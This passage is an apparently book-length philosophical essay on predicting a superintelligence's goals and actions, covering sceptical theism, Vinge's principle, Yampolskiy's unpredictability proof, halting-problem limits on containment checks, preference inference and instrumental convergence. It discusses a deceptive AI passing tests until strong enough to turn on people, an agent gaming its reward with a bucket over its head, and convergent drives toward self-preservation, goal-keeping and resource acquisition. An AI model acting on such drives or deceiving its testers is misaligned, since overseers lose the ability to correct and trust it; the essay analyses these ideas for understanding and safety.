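Rowe tried again, this time generalizing from a sample. He argued that no good we know of would justify God in allowing certain horrors, so probably no good at all would. A gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper and never seen one flower in early spring might reason the same way. But a gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about all peppers, and the goods we know of may also be an unrepresentative sample.

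Michael Bergmann argued that we can't tell which gardener we resemble. He held that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. He said the same about evils, and about the ways in which a good can depend on allowing an evil. He later added that we may misjudge the value of a complicated situation. Bergmann claims only that we don't know whether our sample is misleading. Rowe admitted that objections like this had "somewhat diminished" his confidence in the inference.

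Not knowing what goods there are is very different from not knowing how goods depend on evils. If there are goods we can't conceive of, God may have goals we can't express, just as Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds can't express some adult goals. If we are only missing the connections, God may want things we fully understand but pursue them by means we don't. Believers could explain the fawn's suffering with the second possibility alone, so even a successful defence of God's hidden reasons wouldn't show that any goal is beyond human concepts.

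### Rescue, promises and comfort

Critics say this much doubt can't be limited to the case of the fawn. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* gives the example of a walker who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance. But if some good that people can't see might justify the suffering, the walker seems to have no idea whether a rescue would do more good than harm.

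Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to help, although that assumes they can recognise his commands. Others use Wykstra's distinction between having a reason to allow an evil and the evil itself serving a purpose. Parents may stop forcing a child to do homework because the freedom teaches responsibility, even if a resulting bad mark serves no purpose. Similarly, God may have a reason not to prevent an evil himself even if nothing good depends on it happening, so a person who prevents it would not spoil any plan.

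Bergmann and others suggest that our knowledge of good and evil may be adequate for human decisions even if it is inadequate for judging God's. An image from Peter van Inwagen, another sceptical theist, fits this idea, though he used it to make a different point. A Greek mariner judges by eye that a mountain is thirty miles away, and uses the same method to conclude that the sun is also thirty miles away. He can still steer by the mountain even though his estimate for the sun is badly wrong.

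Nobody, believer or not, knows all the consequences of a rescue. The unseen ones could be good or bad, and unless the walker has some reason to expect one more than the other, he or she should decide based on the visible reasons. This is harder for believers, because they think God has a sufficient reason for any suffering he allows. People who live alongside a powerful mind with unknown purposes have no such assurance, so they have less reason to stand aside.

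Hidden reasons also make it hard to trust what a greater mind says. Suppose God is deceiving us into thinking that the Earth is very old. Most believers would reply that he could have no good reason for such a deception, but sceptical theists can't rely on our failure to think of one. They can say that we know the Earth's age from studying rocks, without first having to rule out divine deception. That answer works less well for anything people know only because God told them.

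Rowe's example is the promise of eternal life. For all a sceptical theist knows, redeeming Satan and the other fallen angels would be a far greater good that God could achieve only by letting faithful human beings perish. Appealing to a special revelation would mean relying on God's word again. If the being were less remote, people could check some of its statements. A good record would be evidence of honesty where they could check, though the being might have reasons to lie only where they couldn't.

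Rowe's other objection is that the comparison with parents counts against God, even if it does show why God's reasons might be hard to understand. A small child in hospital may not understand why strangers are giving it horrible medicine, but loving parents who can't explain will still sit by the bed and comfort it. Many people, including the Holocaust victims Rowe mentions, have suffered terribly without any sense that God was with them.

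Sceptical theists can reply that God's silence might also serve an unseen good. Rowe concedes that he can't refute this. But the reply makes their view much less informative, because hidden reasons are equally consistent with God comforting people and with God leaving them alone.

### When a hypothesis gives no number

In *The Design Argument* (2018), the philosopher Elliott Sober finds a similar problem in two arguments for a designer. One starts from the complex features of living things, and the other from the fact that life could not exist if certain physical constants were a little different. Sober objects that we can't say how probable any of this would be if there were a designer unless we have independent evidence about what the designer wants and can do. It would be circular to infer from eyes that the designer wanted eyes, and then count eyes as support for a designer.

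The same objection applies to some arguments against a designer. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible designer would not have made the panda's clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone it uses to strip bamboo. Sober replies that we don't know whether a designer would have wanted pandas to have better thumbs.

The reasoning depends on a general view of evidence. Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that when hypotheses give observations only probabilities, an observation can favour one hypothesis over another but can't confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis considered on its own. Nor is a hypothesis refuted just because it gave the observation a low probability. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win a fair lottery, but its winning doesn't make it unlikely that the lottery was fair.

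Suppose the machine that leaves towers across a desert puts its next one on a hilltop. If it wants to send signals, the probability of that choice might be 0.8. If it chooses sites at random and a tenth of them are hilltops, the probability is 0.1. The third hypothesis is that the machine has goals we can't understand.

| Hypothesis | Probability of a hilltop | Probability of lower ground |
|---|---|---|
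| It wants to send signals | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It chooses sites by chance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| It has goals beyond us | No number | No number |

A hilltop site is 8 times as likely under signalling as under chance (0.8/0.1). If we thought beforehand that these two explanations were equally likely and the only ones possible, we should now give signalling a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If we had given it a probability of 1 per cent, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of only about 7 per cent. A site on lower ground would instead be 4.5 times as likely under chance as under signalling (0.9/0.2).

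We can't include the hypothesis that the machine's goals are beyond us in this comparison. To calculate how likely a hilltop would be under that hypothesis, we would have to say which goals the machine might have, how likely each one is, and how likely a hilltop would be under each. If we guessed 0.8, the hypothesis would fit as well as signalling does, and if we guessed 0.01, it would fit ten times worse than chance, so the result would depend entirely on the guess. Neither the hilltop nor a site on lower ground could therefore be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

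If we treat the machine as equally likely to prefer any site, the probability of a hilltop is 0.1, the same as for chance, so the observation can't distinguish the machine's choice from chance. Assuming instead that the machine wanted a tower on exactly this hill raises the probability to 1. That goal is easy to state, but we would have made it up after seeing where the tower went.

Archaeologists often recognise a tool before they know what it was for, but they already know a lot about its makers, so their success doesn't show that this requirement is too strict. The team at Monte Sierpe in Peru didn't know why anyone had dug thousands of holes there, but it knew that people had dug them, and that people carry food, trade and keep accounts. Such partial knowledge can give at least rough probabilities.

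### Neither trust nor fear

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Philo asks what we can infer from the world about whoever made it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humean Arguments from Evil against Theism*, he considers four possibilities: the creator or creators are supremely good, supremely malicious, a mixture of both, or neither. Philo prefers the last, which means the creator is indifferent to our welfare. We can understand and test indifference, so he is not saying that the creator's motives are inscrutable.

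Paul Draper has developed a modern version of this argument. Pain and pleasure mostly serve a biological function, discouraging animals from harmful behaviour and rewarding useful behaviour. This is roughly what we would expect if nobody had arranged them for our good or harm, whereas we might expect a good God to also give them a moral role, such as rewarding virtue. Perrine replies that if God exists, we probably know too little about his reasons to predict the pattern of pain and pleasure, so we can't compare the two hypotheses effectively. If he is right, suffering can't be used as evidence against God, but believers also can't use the happier parts of the same pattern as evidence that God is good.

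Danaher compares sceptical theism to Bostrom's warning that an AI might behave well in tests and turn on people once it was strong enough. Just as sceptical theists won't infer that an evil is pointless because it seems pointless, Bostrom won't infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe. Danaher suggests that we might reject Bostrom's warning as absurd, since it would imply that even a self-driving car might be biding its time, or we might take it more seriously than Bostrom does and stop all AI research. He doesn't choose between these conclusions.

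The parallel is imperfect, because Bostrom's warning doesn't need an inscrutable motive. His AI behaves well because it expects people to stop it otherwise, which is easy to understand. Suppose a safe AI and a deceptive one would each pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. We then learn nothing from a pass about which one we have. But if the deceptive AI would pass a test it didn't recognise only 30 per cent of the time, and the safe one still 95 per cent, a safe AI would be about three times as likely to pass as a deceptive one. People can design such a test only because they have some idea of what the deceptive AI wants and how it would try to get it.

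Danaher also quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how people could reason or bargain with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". If a machine's motives were that far beyond us, we couldn't assume that its apparent kindness or hostility was real, or predict that it would betray us. We might still have good reason to be careful around it, but that reason would have to come from something we did know about it, such as how much damage it could do.

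## Mathematical results on predicting a more capable agent

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved a few results about predicting an agent more capable than its observers, although nobody can calculate how probable an action is under a goal that nobody can describe. Most of these results concern actions, and several have little to do with intelligence. One important result concerns goals, and it applies to people and thermostats as much as to superintelligences.

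### Vinge's Principle

Vinge's Principle is a more exact version of Campbell's complaint about superhuman characters. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that when a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A player who could predict Deep Blue's every move would play chess as well as Deep Blue.

The condition about perfect play excludes games like tic-tac-toe. An adult who knows the basic strategy never loses, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. The adult might not guess which of two equally good squares the superintelligence would choose, but neither choice would surprise them.

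The principle also assumes that the predictor has no help from a machine. A reader of Arbital's page asked whether we couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. In principle we could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who spent one second on each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations, and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute move. The reader suspected that Deep Blue is therefore only faster than us, not more intelligent. That may be right, but the prediction would still come too late to be useful.

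But a child could forecast every move Deep Blue made by using a second copy that ran identically. So the principle limits only what people can foresee in their heads, without the right equipment. People can copy software, whereas the scientists in *Solaris* had no second copy of the ocean they were studying.

### Yampolskiy's proof, line by line

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned this reasoning into a proof about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

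1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" in line 1 means getting every decision right, or at least every one that matters. Someone might correctly predict 95 of every 100 decisions a superintelligence makes but miss the five brilliant ones. That person couldn't match the superintelligence, so there would be no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts this and says his result leaves room for forecasts that are better than random.

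Line 2 is safe in chess because anyone can move the pieces. It is less safe when carrying out a decision takes skill. For example, a patient can predict that a surgeon will remove an appendix without being able to perform the operation.

Line 3 is the weakest, because someone can predict an agent's decisions without being as smart as the agent. A pupil can copy a neighbour's answers without understanding the subject, and the people of Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk, which required no skill in philosophy. Similarly, people might predict an AI by running a copy of it, by studying its habits, or because its situation leaves only one sensible option. To make line 3 true, we have to add that the person predicts every decision, even in unfamiliar situations, without any such help. It would then be hard to deny that the person was as smart as the superintelligence,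 at least if being smart means making good decisions.

Line 4 is true by definition. With the additions to line 3, line 5 follows, which means no unaided person could foresee every decision of a mind that decides better than any person. This limits our ability to predict the mind's means, even if we know its goal from the start. The proof would apply in full to a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

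We can sometimes know that every action available to a machine is harmless without knowing which one it will choose, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but a roulette wheel surprises everybody despite having no intelligence.

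He quotes people who disagree with him. Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also thought that people could narrow down the future by working out what the creators of such minds were likely to value, since powerful machines could make the world fit those values closely. This second forecast assumes that the creators manage to pass on their values, which the builders of Golem XIV failed to do. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we could at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. None of these forecasts conflicts with the proof, because they describe where the machine will end up, not the steps it will take.

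### Uncertain moves and a near-certain result

Chess ratings let us put rough numbers on both parts of Vingean uncertainty: ignorance of the next move and confidence about the result.

We can measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a known fact has none. In general, we multiply each outcome's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and add up the results. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator thinks each is equally likely. The spectator's uncertainty about the next move is then log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

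For the result, we can use the Elo system, which rates chess players by their past games. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If Deep Blue is rated 800 points above its opponent, its expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If we ignore draws, it wins 99 games in 100, and the spectator's uncertainty about the result is about 0.08 bits. The spectator is over fifty times as uncertain about the next move. If every move in a 40-move game were as hard to guess as the first, the uncertainty about the moves would total about 173 bits, while the uncertainty about the result would still be about 0.08 bits.

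With a lead of only 400 points, the uncertainty about the result would be about 0.44 bits. A larger gap in ability therefore makes the result easier to predict, but it doesn't make the moves easier to guess and probably makes them harder.

RandomBlue draws its moves at random from the spectator's own forecast, and the uncertainty about its next move is also 4.3 bits. But if RandomBlue is 800 points weaker than its opponent, the spectator can be as confident of its loss as of Deep Blue's win.

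A spectator can have identical beliefs about each move Deep Blue and RandomBlue will make, yet opposite beliefs about the result. Suppose that in each position only one of the 20 moves keeps a winning advantage, and the spectator can't tell which. Deep Blue plays it every time, while RandomBlue plays it one time in 20, so its chance of playing it ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion. The spectator gives each move a probability of 5 per cent in both cases, but expects Deep Blue's move, whichever it is, to be the good one. A spectator who could work out the consequences of every move would know the good move in advance and would make different forecasts for the two programs.

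Confidence about the result depends entirely on knowing the goal. If a spectator hears that the programmers tossed a coin to decide whether Deep Blue would try to win or lose, the next move is about as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to about one bit. Learning the goal would remove nearly all of that uncertainty, whereas knowing the next move might hardly reduce it.

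### Strategies that nobody has thought of

People can list the legal moves in a chess position, but not everything a machine might do in the world. Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do.

How well a weaker agent can predict a stronger one depends on the domain. A chess novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence that could only mark squares in tic-tac-toe would be easy to contain. But every game takes place in the real world, which is much more complicated than any game. If the superintelligence could use its own circuits as a radio, it might get onto the Internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

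In the weaker form of uncontainability, people wouldn't have thought of the agent's strategy but could see why it works once shown it. Chess players are often in this position after a computer makes a surprising move. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it in advance. The standard example is an 11th-century householder, who couldn't have made sense of a sketch of an air conditioner.

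Yampolskiy collects arguments about how far a superintelligence would be uncontainable in this strong sense. People understand human psychology poorly, and earlier discoveries about how to exploit it often came as a surprise, so there are probably more to come. People in the 10th century also couldn't have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and we have no special reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But some domains seem well understood. For example, even an arbitrarily clever agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The fact that we see no aliens is also weak evidence against some spectacular surprises, such as faster-than-light travel, which would have made it easier for them to get here.

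The historical argument is fairly persuasive about methods, but it suggests that goals are easier to understand. A visitor from the 10th century would need a long explanation of a credit card but would have little trouble understanding why someone used one to buy bread.

A baffling strategy also does not show that the agent behind it is superior. Arbital points out that an AI might be less competent than people overall and still search among possibilities that they find hard to think about. Many anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

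### No program can check every program

Other results come from computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't compute, however much time they have. Its most famous theorem concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

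Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this theorem to argue that nobody could build a perfect safety check. Suppose that somebody had a checker that could say, for any program and any data, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T, together with its input, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on its input.
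2. Harm people.

T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody. The new program therefore harms people if and only if T stops, because it must finish running T before it reaches its second instruction. We could use the checker's verdict on the new program to determine whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no such checker can exist.

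Henry Gordon Rice had published a much more general result in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. To see why, we can use the same trick with "Print a poem" in place of "Harm people", which proves that no program can perfectly detect programs that print poems.

These proofs don't involve intelligence. The program that defeats the checker is two lines long, and T could be something a student wrote by mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues bring in superintelligence by separately assuming that it would have to be able to run any program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that this ability doesn't make a machine unpredictable. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry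 out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

The theorem also allows people to check particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is plainly safe. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Yampolskiy is otherwise very pessimistic about controlling AI, but he agrees in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it fully.

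The *busy beaver*, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, shows how simple an unpredictable program can be. It is a machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can, and then stops. Size is the number of internal states, and no general method can identify the busy beaver for every size. The best five-state machine they knew of writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, mathematicians still couldn't prove that about 40 other five-state machines would never stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 and confirmed that the best known machine was the busy beaver. Five-state machines aren't intelligent, but people took more than sixty years after the problem was invented to finish predicting what they do. The result also shows that a problem with no general solution can have solvable cases.

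A checker can avoid the theorem by making errors in only one direction. It can approve a program when it finds a proof of safety and reject all others, including some safe ones. Engineers have formally verified restricted programs in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would work for a machine that has to deal with epidemics and poverty, because its input would be the state of the world. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from the world's complexity, and Turing's theorem adds little to it. They also acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and that people sensibly go on using phones.

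Rice's theorem also covers only which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how it computes them, so it doesn't rule out counting a machine's internal states, for instance. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its outputs. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies had been identical. Containment may be similar, because a machine could write a secret in its memory and then erase it, and somebody watching the memory could read the secret even though it never appeared in the output. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem alone that no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent or contained.

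This doesn't show that such a program is possible. Fox proves that some properties of the "how" kind are undecidable too, and suspects that containment is one of them. But time limits make some questions easier. For example, anyone can find out whether a program does something in its first million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps.

None of these results supports the idea of inexpressible goals. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as a paperclip maximiser would, even though the goal of making paperclips is easy to understand. Applying the theorem also requires defining the behaviour in question, so it can't be applied to a goal that no human concept captures.

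### Predicting the whole without the details

We seem unable to find out what some processes will do after a million steps without following every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility* and suggests that it explains why people find many complex systems so hard to understand. We may still be able to predict a lot about such a process if we don't need every detail.

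Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on 256 very simple systems. Each is a row of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 146, the row soon looks random. They divided it into groups of three cells and recorded, at every third step, whether each group was all black. These black groups follow a much simpler rule, in which a group stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous recorded step. We can therefore predict that a run of ten black groups will shrink to eight, then six, and be gone after fifteen steps, without knowing what any other cell is doing.

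They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules, but many of the coarser systems are as complicated as the originals. Nobody had proved that rule 146 has no shortcut. The only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. The simple forecast they found for it is trivial, namely that one particular pattern of five cells can appear at the start but never afterwards. They could construct better examples artificially, by running rule 110 alongside a predictable rule and ignoring rule 110.

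*Prediction* (2010) gives a more useful example from physics. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the people who work there can still predict quite well how warm the room will be.

The result of a chess game is also a coarse description, since it leaves out every move. A superintelligence's behaviour may not have a predictable outline, and any such outline may leave out what people most want to know. But the lack of a shortcut for predicting the details doesn't show that nothing important is predictable.

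### Why behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants

So far, the observer has either known the agent's goal or chosen a behaviour to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who has to discover the goal. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people watching machines.

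An agent can be described in two parts. Its *reward function*, R, gives a value to each action in each situation. Its *planner*, *p*, which includes all the agent's good sense, biases and stupidity, turns those values into a *policy*, π, so that *p*(R) = π. The policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation. The observer can see π and has to work out both *p* and R.

Suppose a woman comes to two doors and takes the one on the left. At least three explanations fit.

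| Explanation | Value of left | Value of right | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes left | 1 | 0 | She takes the door with the highest value |
| She likes right | −1 | 0 | She takes the door with the lowest value |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | She takes the left door out of habit |

The second explanation fits her behaviour as well as the others do, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. So the woman might want anything, provided that she pursues it badly in a way that produces the behaviour we see.

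Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Even if she fetches a key when someone locks the left door, she could be following a sufficiently elaborate habit rather than trying to get through the door. William James's test with Romeo and the wall also relies on the natural conclusion that such behavior shows what someone wants.

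This matters to anyone who wants to help her. If a builder has to brick up one of the doors, he should leave the left one open under the first explanation and the right one under the second, while under the third it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some possible set of preferences would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

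### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This is Occam's razor, and the second explanation seems to need it. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest full description of the woman's behaviour takes 1,000 pages. No explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter, because it would itself be a shorter description. The habit explanation consists of the same 1,000 pages plus a line saying that she has no preferences, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The explanation that she values whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0 is about as short.

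Reversing an explanation of an agent's behavior also adds almost no complexity. Given the correct values and the correct planner, we can put a minus sign in front of the values and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever values it is given. The two changes cancel out, so the agent's behavior is the same. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent wants something or wants its opposite.

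Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would count against it. A sensible explanation has to identify which of a person's actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect was for chocolate and for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the explanation would have to include a choice between their views. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest is a proof, but it applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, because somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation was one character long. Nobody has a fully satisfactory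 definition of "reasonable".

One objection is that the argument proves too much. We could also put cancelling minus signs into a theory of physics, and no one thinks this makes Occam's razor useless there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, reasonably answers that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but it matters a great deal which one we try to satisfy. Similarly, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict something, with a stance they take to find out what it wants.

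Predicting a superintelligence is therefore easier than pleasing it. If people knew its whole policy, any of the explanations would predict its behavior correctly. In reality they would see only part of the policy and would have to guess how the superintelligence would behave in new situations, where different explanations can lead to different forecasts.

The result also doesn't support the idea of inexpressible goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that too many goals fit the evidence, including many that anyone could understand. We can always say that an agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, just as we could say, after seeing where a tower went, that the desert machine wanted a tower on that exact hill. This answer is useless, but it fits any behaviour we can describe.

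### Assumptions about rationality, and evidence from inside

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine to work out the rest from data.

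A common assumption is that people usually pick the better option and sometimes make random errors. This rules out the possibility that the woman likes the right-hand door but always takes the left. But it handles habits and biases badly, because it treats a consistent mistake as a preference. If the woman turns left only because she used to work on that side of the building, an observer who makes this assumption will become increasingly confident that she prefers the left.

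Davidson's principle of charity plays a similar role in translation. We might have less reason to assume that a superintelligence has familiar desires, but more reason to assume that it is competent. If it did well at every task whose goal people knew, it would be odd if it systematically failed to get what it wanted for itself. This is still an assumption, but a fairly modest one, and it would rule out many explanations.

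Observers can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money.

She may want to win the money, having worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, having judged from his confidence that he will probably beat her. These goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action.

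Suppose, however, that Alice is a program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code clearly shows this difference, which nobody could see by watching the game.

We could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding. If she folds a winning hand, most of us would conclude that she isn't trying to win money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion depends on many assumptions about how people behave. Reading her program also has a limit, since it helps only if a quantity labeled "chance of winning" really is her chance of winning. Brains and neural networks have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what the numbers inside a network represent before they can use them as evidence of what a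 model wants.

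## What can be predicted without knowing the goal

People may have to deal with a superintelligence before anyone knows what it wants. Vinge expected them to face an opaque wall. Nick Bostrom, one of several writers on technology who replied to him in 1998, objected that this claim is stronger than it looks, because it means that people don't know what will follow the arrival of superintelligence and can't find out. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the arrival go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

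Bostrom expected the values of the first superintelligence's makers to shape the future. If they do, the future should follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each ending in a world with as much as possible of something the makers valued. People might know which track they were on and still not know what the end would look like. For example, if a machine is going to maximise pleasure, we still have to work out which physical structure contains the most pleasure, and we wouldn't know what living in such a world would feel like. In that sense, Bostrom thought, we might understand such minds no better than goldfish understand us, but we could still make useful predictions about them.

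The economist Robin Hanson asked Vinge to take back the image of the wall, since Vinge himself liked to think about what lay behind it. In his response, which Hanson posted as *Singularity* (1998), Vinge made the more modest claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Few of his critics would deny this claim, which leaves open how much people could foresee.

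### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One is to look at its design. If its makers can reliably give it a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and we may be able to guess the goal in advance from who the makers are. Golem XIV's builders could not do this reliably, and real designers have had similar trouble on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives an example from earlier research in which designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head.

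Another way to predict an AI's motives is through inheritance. If engineers copied a human brain into a computer in enough detail, the copy might keep that person's motives, even after they made it far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives. Researchers have tested whether language models, which learn from human writing, pick up human motives from it.

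Bostrom's remaining method is the only one of the three that could help with a mind like the ocean in *Solaris*, which has no known makers and no human ancestry. If nearly every final goal gives an agent a reason to do a certain thing, we can expect the agent to do it even if we don't know its goal. This should work better for more intelligent agents, because they are better at noticing what would help them.

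### Why intelligence might not settle the goal

We need the third method because very intelligent minds may not all want the same things. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A program that finds the shortest route to a hospital can also find the shortest route to a casino without becoming any less intelligent.

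Bostrom finds support for the thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still want only paperclips. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

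An intelligent being could have goals that seem irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he ignores. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. He might, for example, schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

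The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for at least one goal, even a being with that goal, unlimited intelligence and unlimited time would fail if it tried to design an efficient machine to pursue it.

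The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that people could easily build a machine with whichever goal they chose.

### Instrumental convergence

The third method relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The idea has precedents in philosophy. John Rawls, for instance, based much of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. Bostrom discusses five convergent goals for machines and acknowledges exceptions to each.

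| Instrumental goal | Why most agents would have it | When an agent might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | It can then go on working for its final goal | A copy will carry on the work |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with a different goal would work for that instead | Others will deal with it only if it changes |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can rely on experts, and thinking is costly |
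| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Learning to use the technology costs too much |
| More resources | Most projects use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to collect |

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as his example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

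Even a superintelligence that cared only about one planet would have a use for the resources of the rest of the galaxy, because it could build defences there, or computers to plan how best to use the planet. Once it could make probes that copy themselves, it would need to launch only one. This is why Bostrom expects a machine with no rivals to spread through space whatever its goal, though he doesn't claim to foresee how.

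Honest Annie's apparent wish to be left undisturbed fits this pattern, since a mind with almost any long project would share it.

### What the pipes and cables show

The same reasoning also works backwards, from behaviour to the presence of a goal. Yudkowsky's *Instrumental Convergence* (2025) explains what explorers can infer from the alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether its builders were making cars or computers, but most kinds of manufacturing require moving materials. The best route for a pipe stays the same from day to day, so it makes sense to use a hard one. Most manufacturing also needs energy, and superconductors carry electricity with very little loss. The explorers can therefore conclude that somebody built the structure for a purpose.

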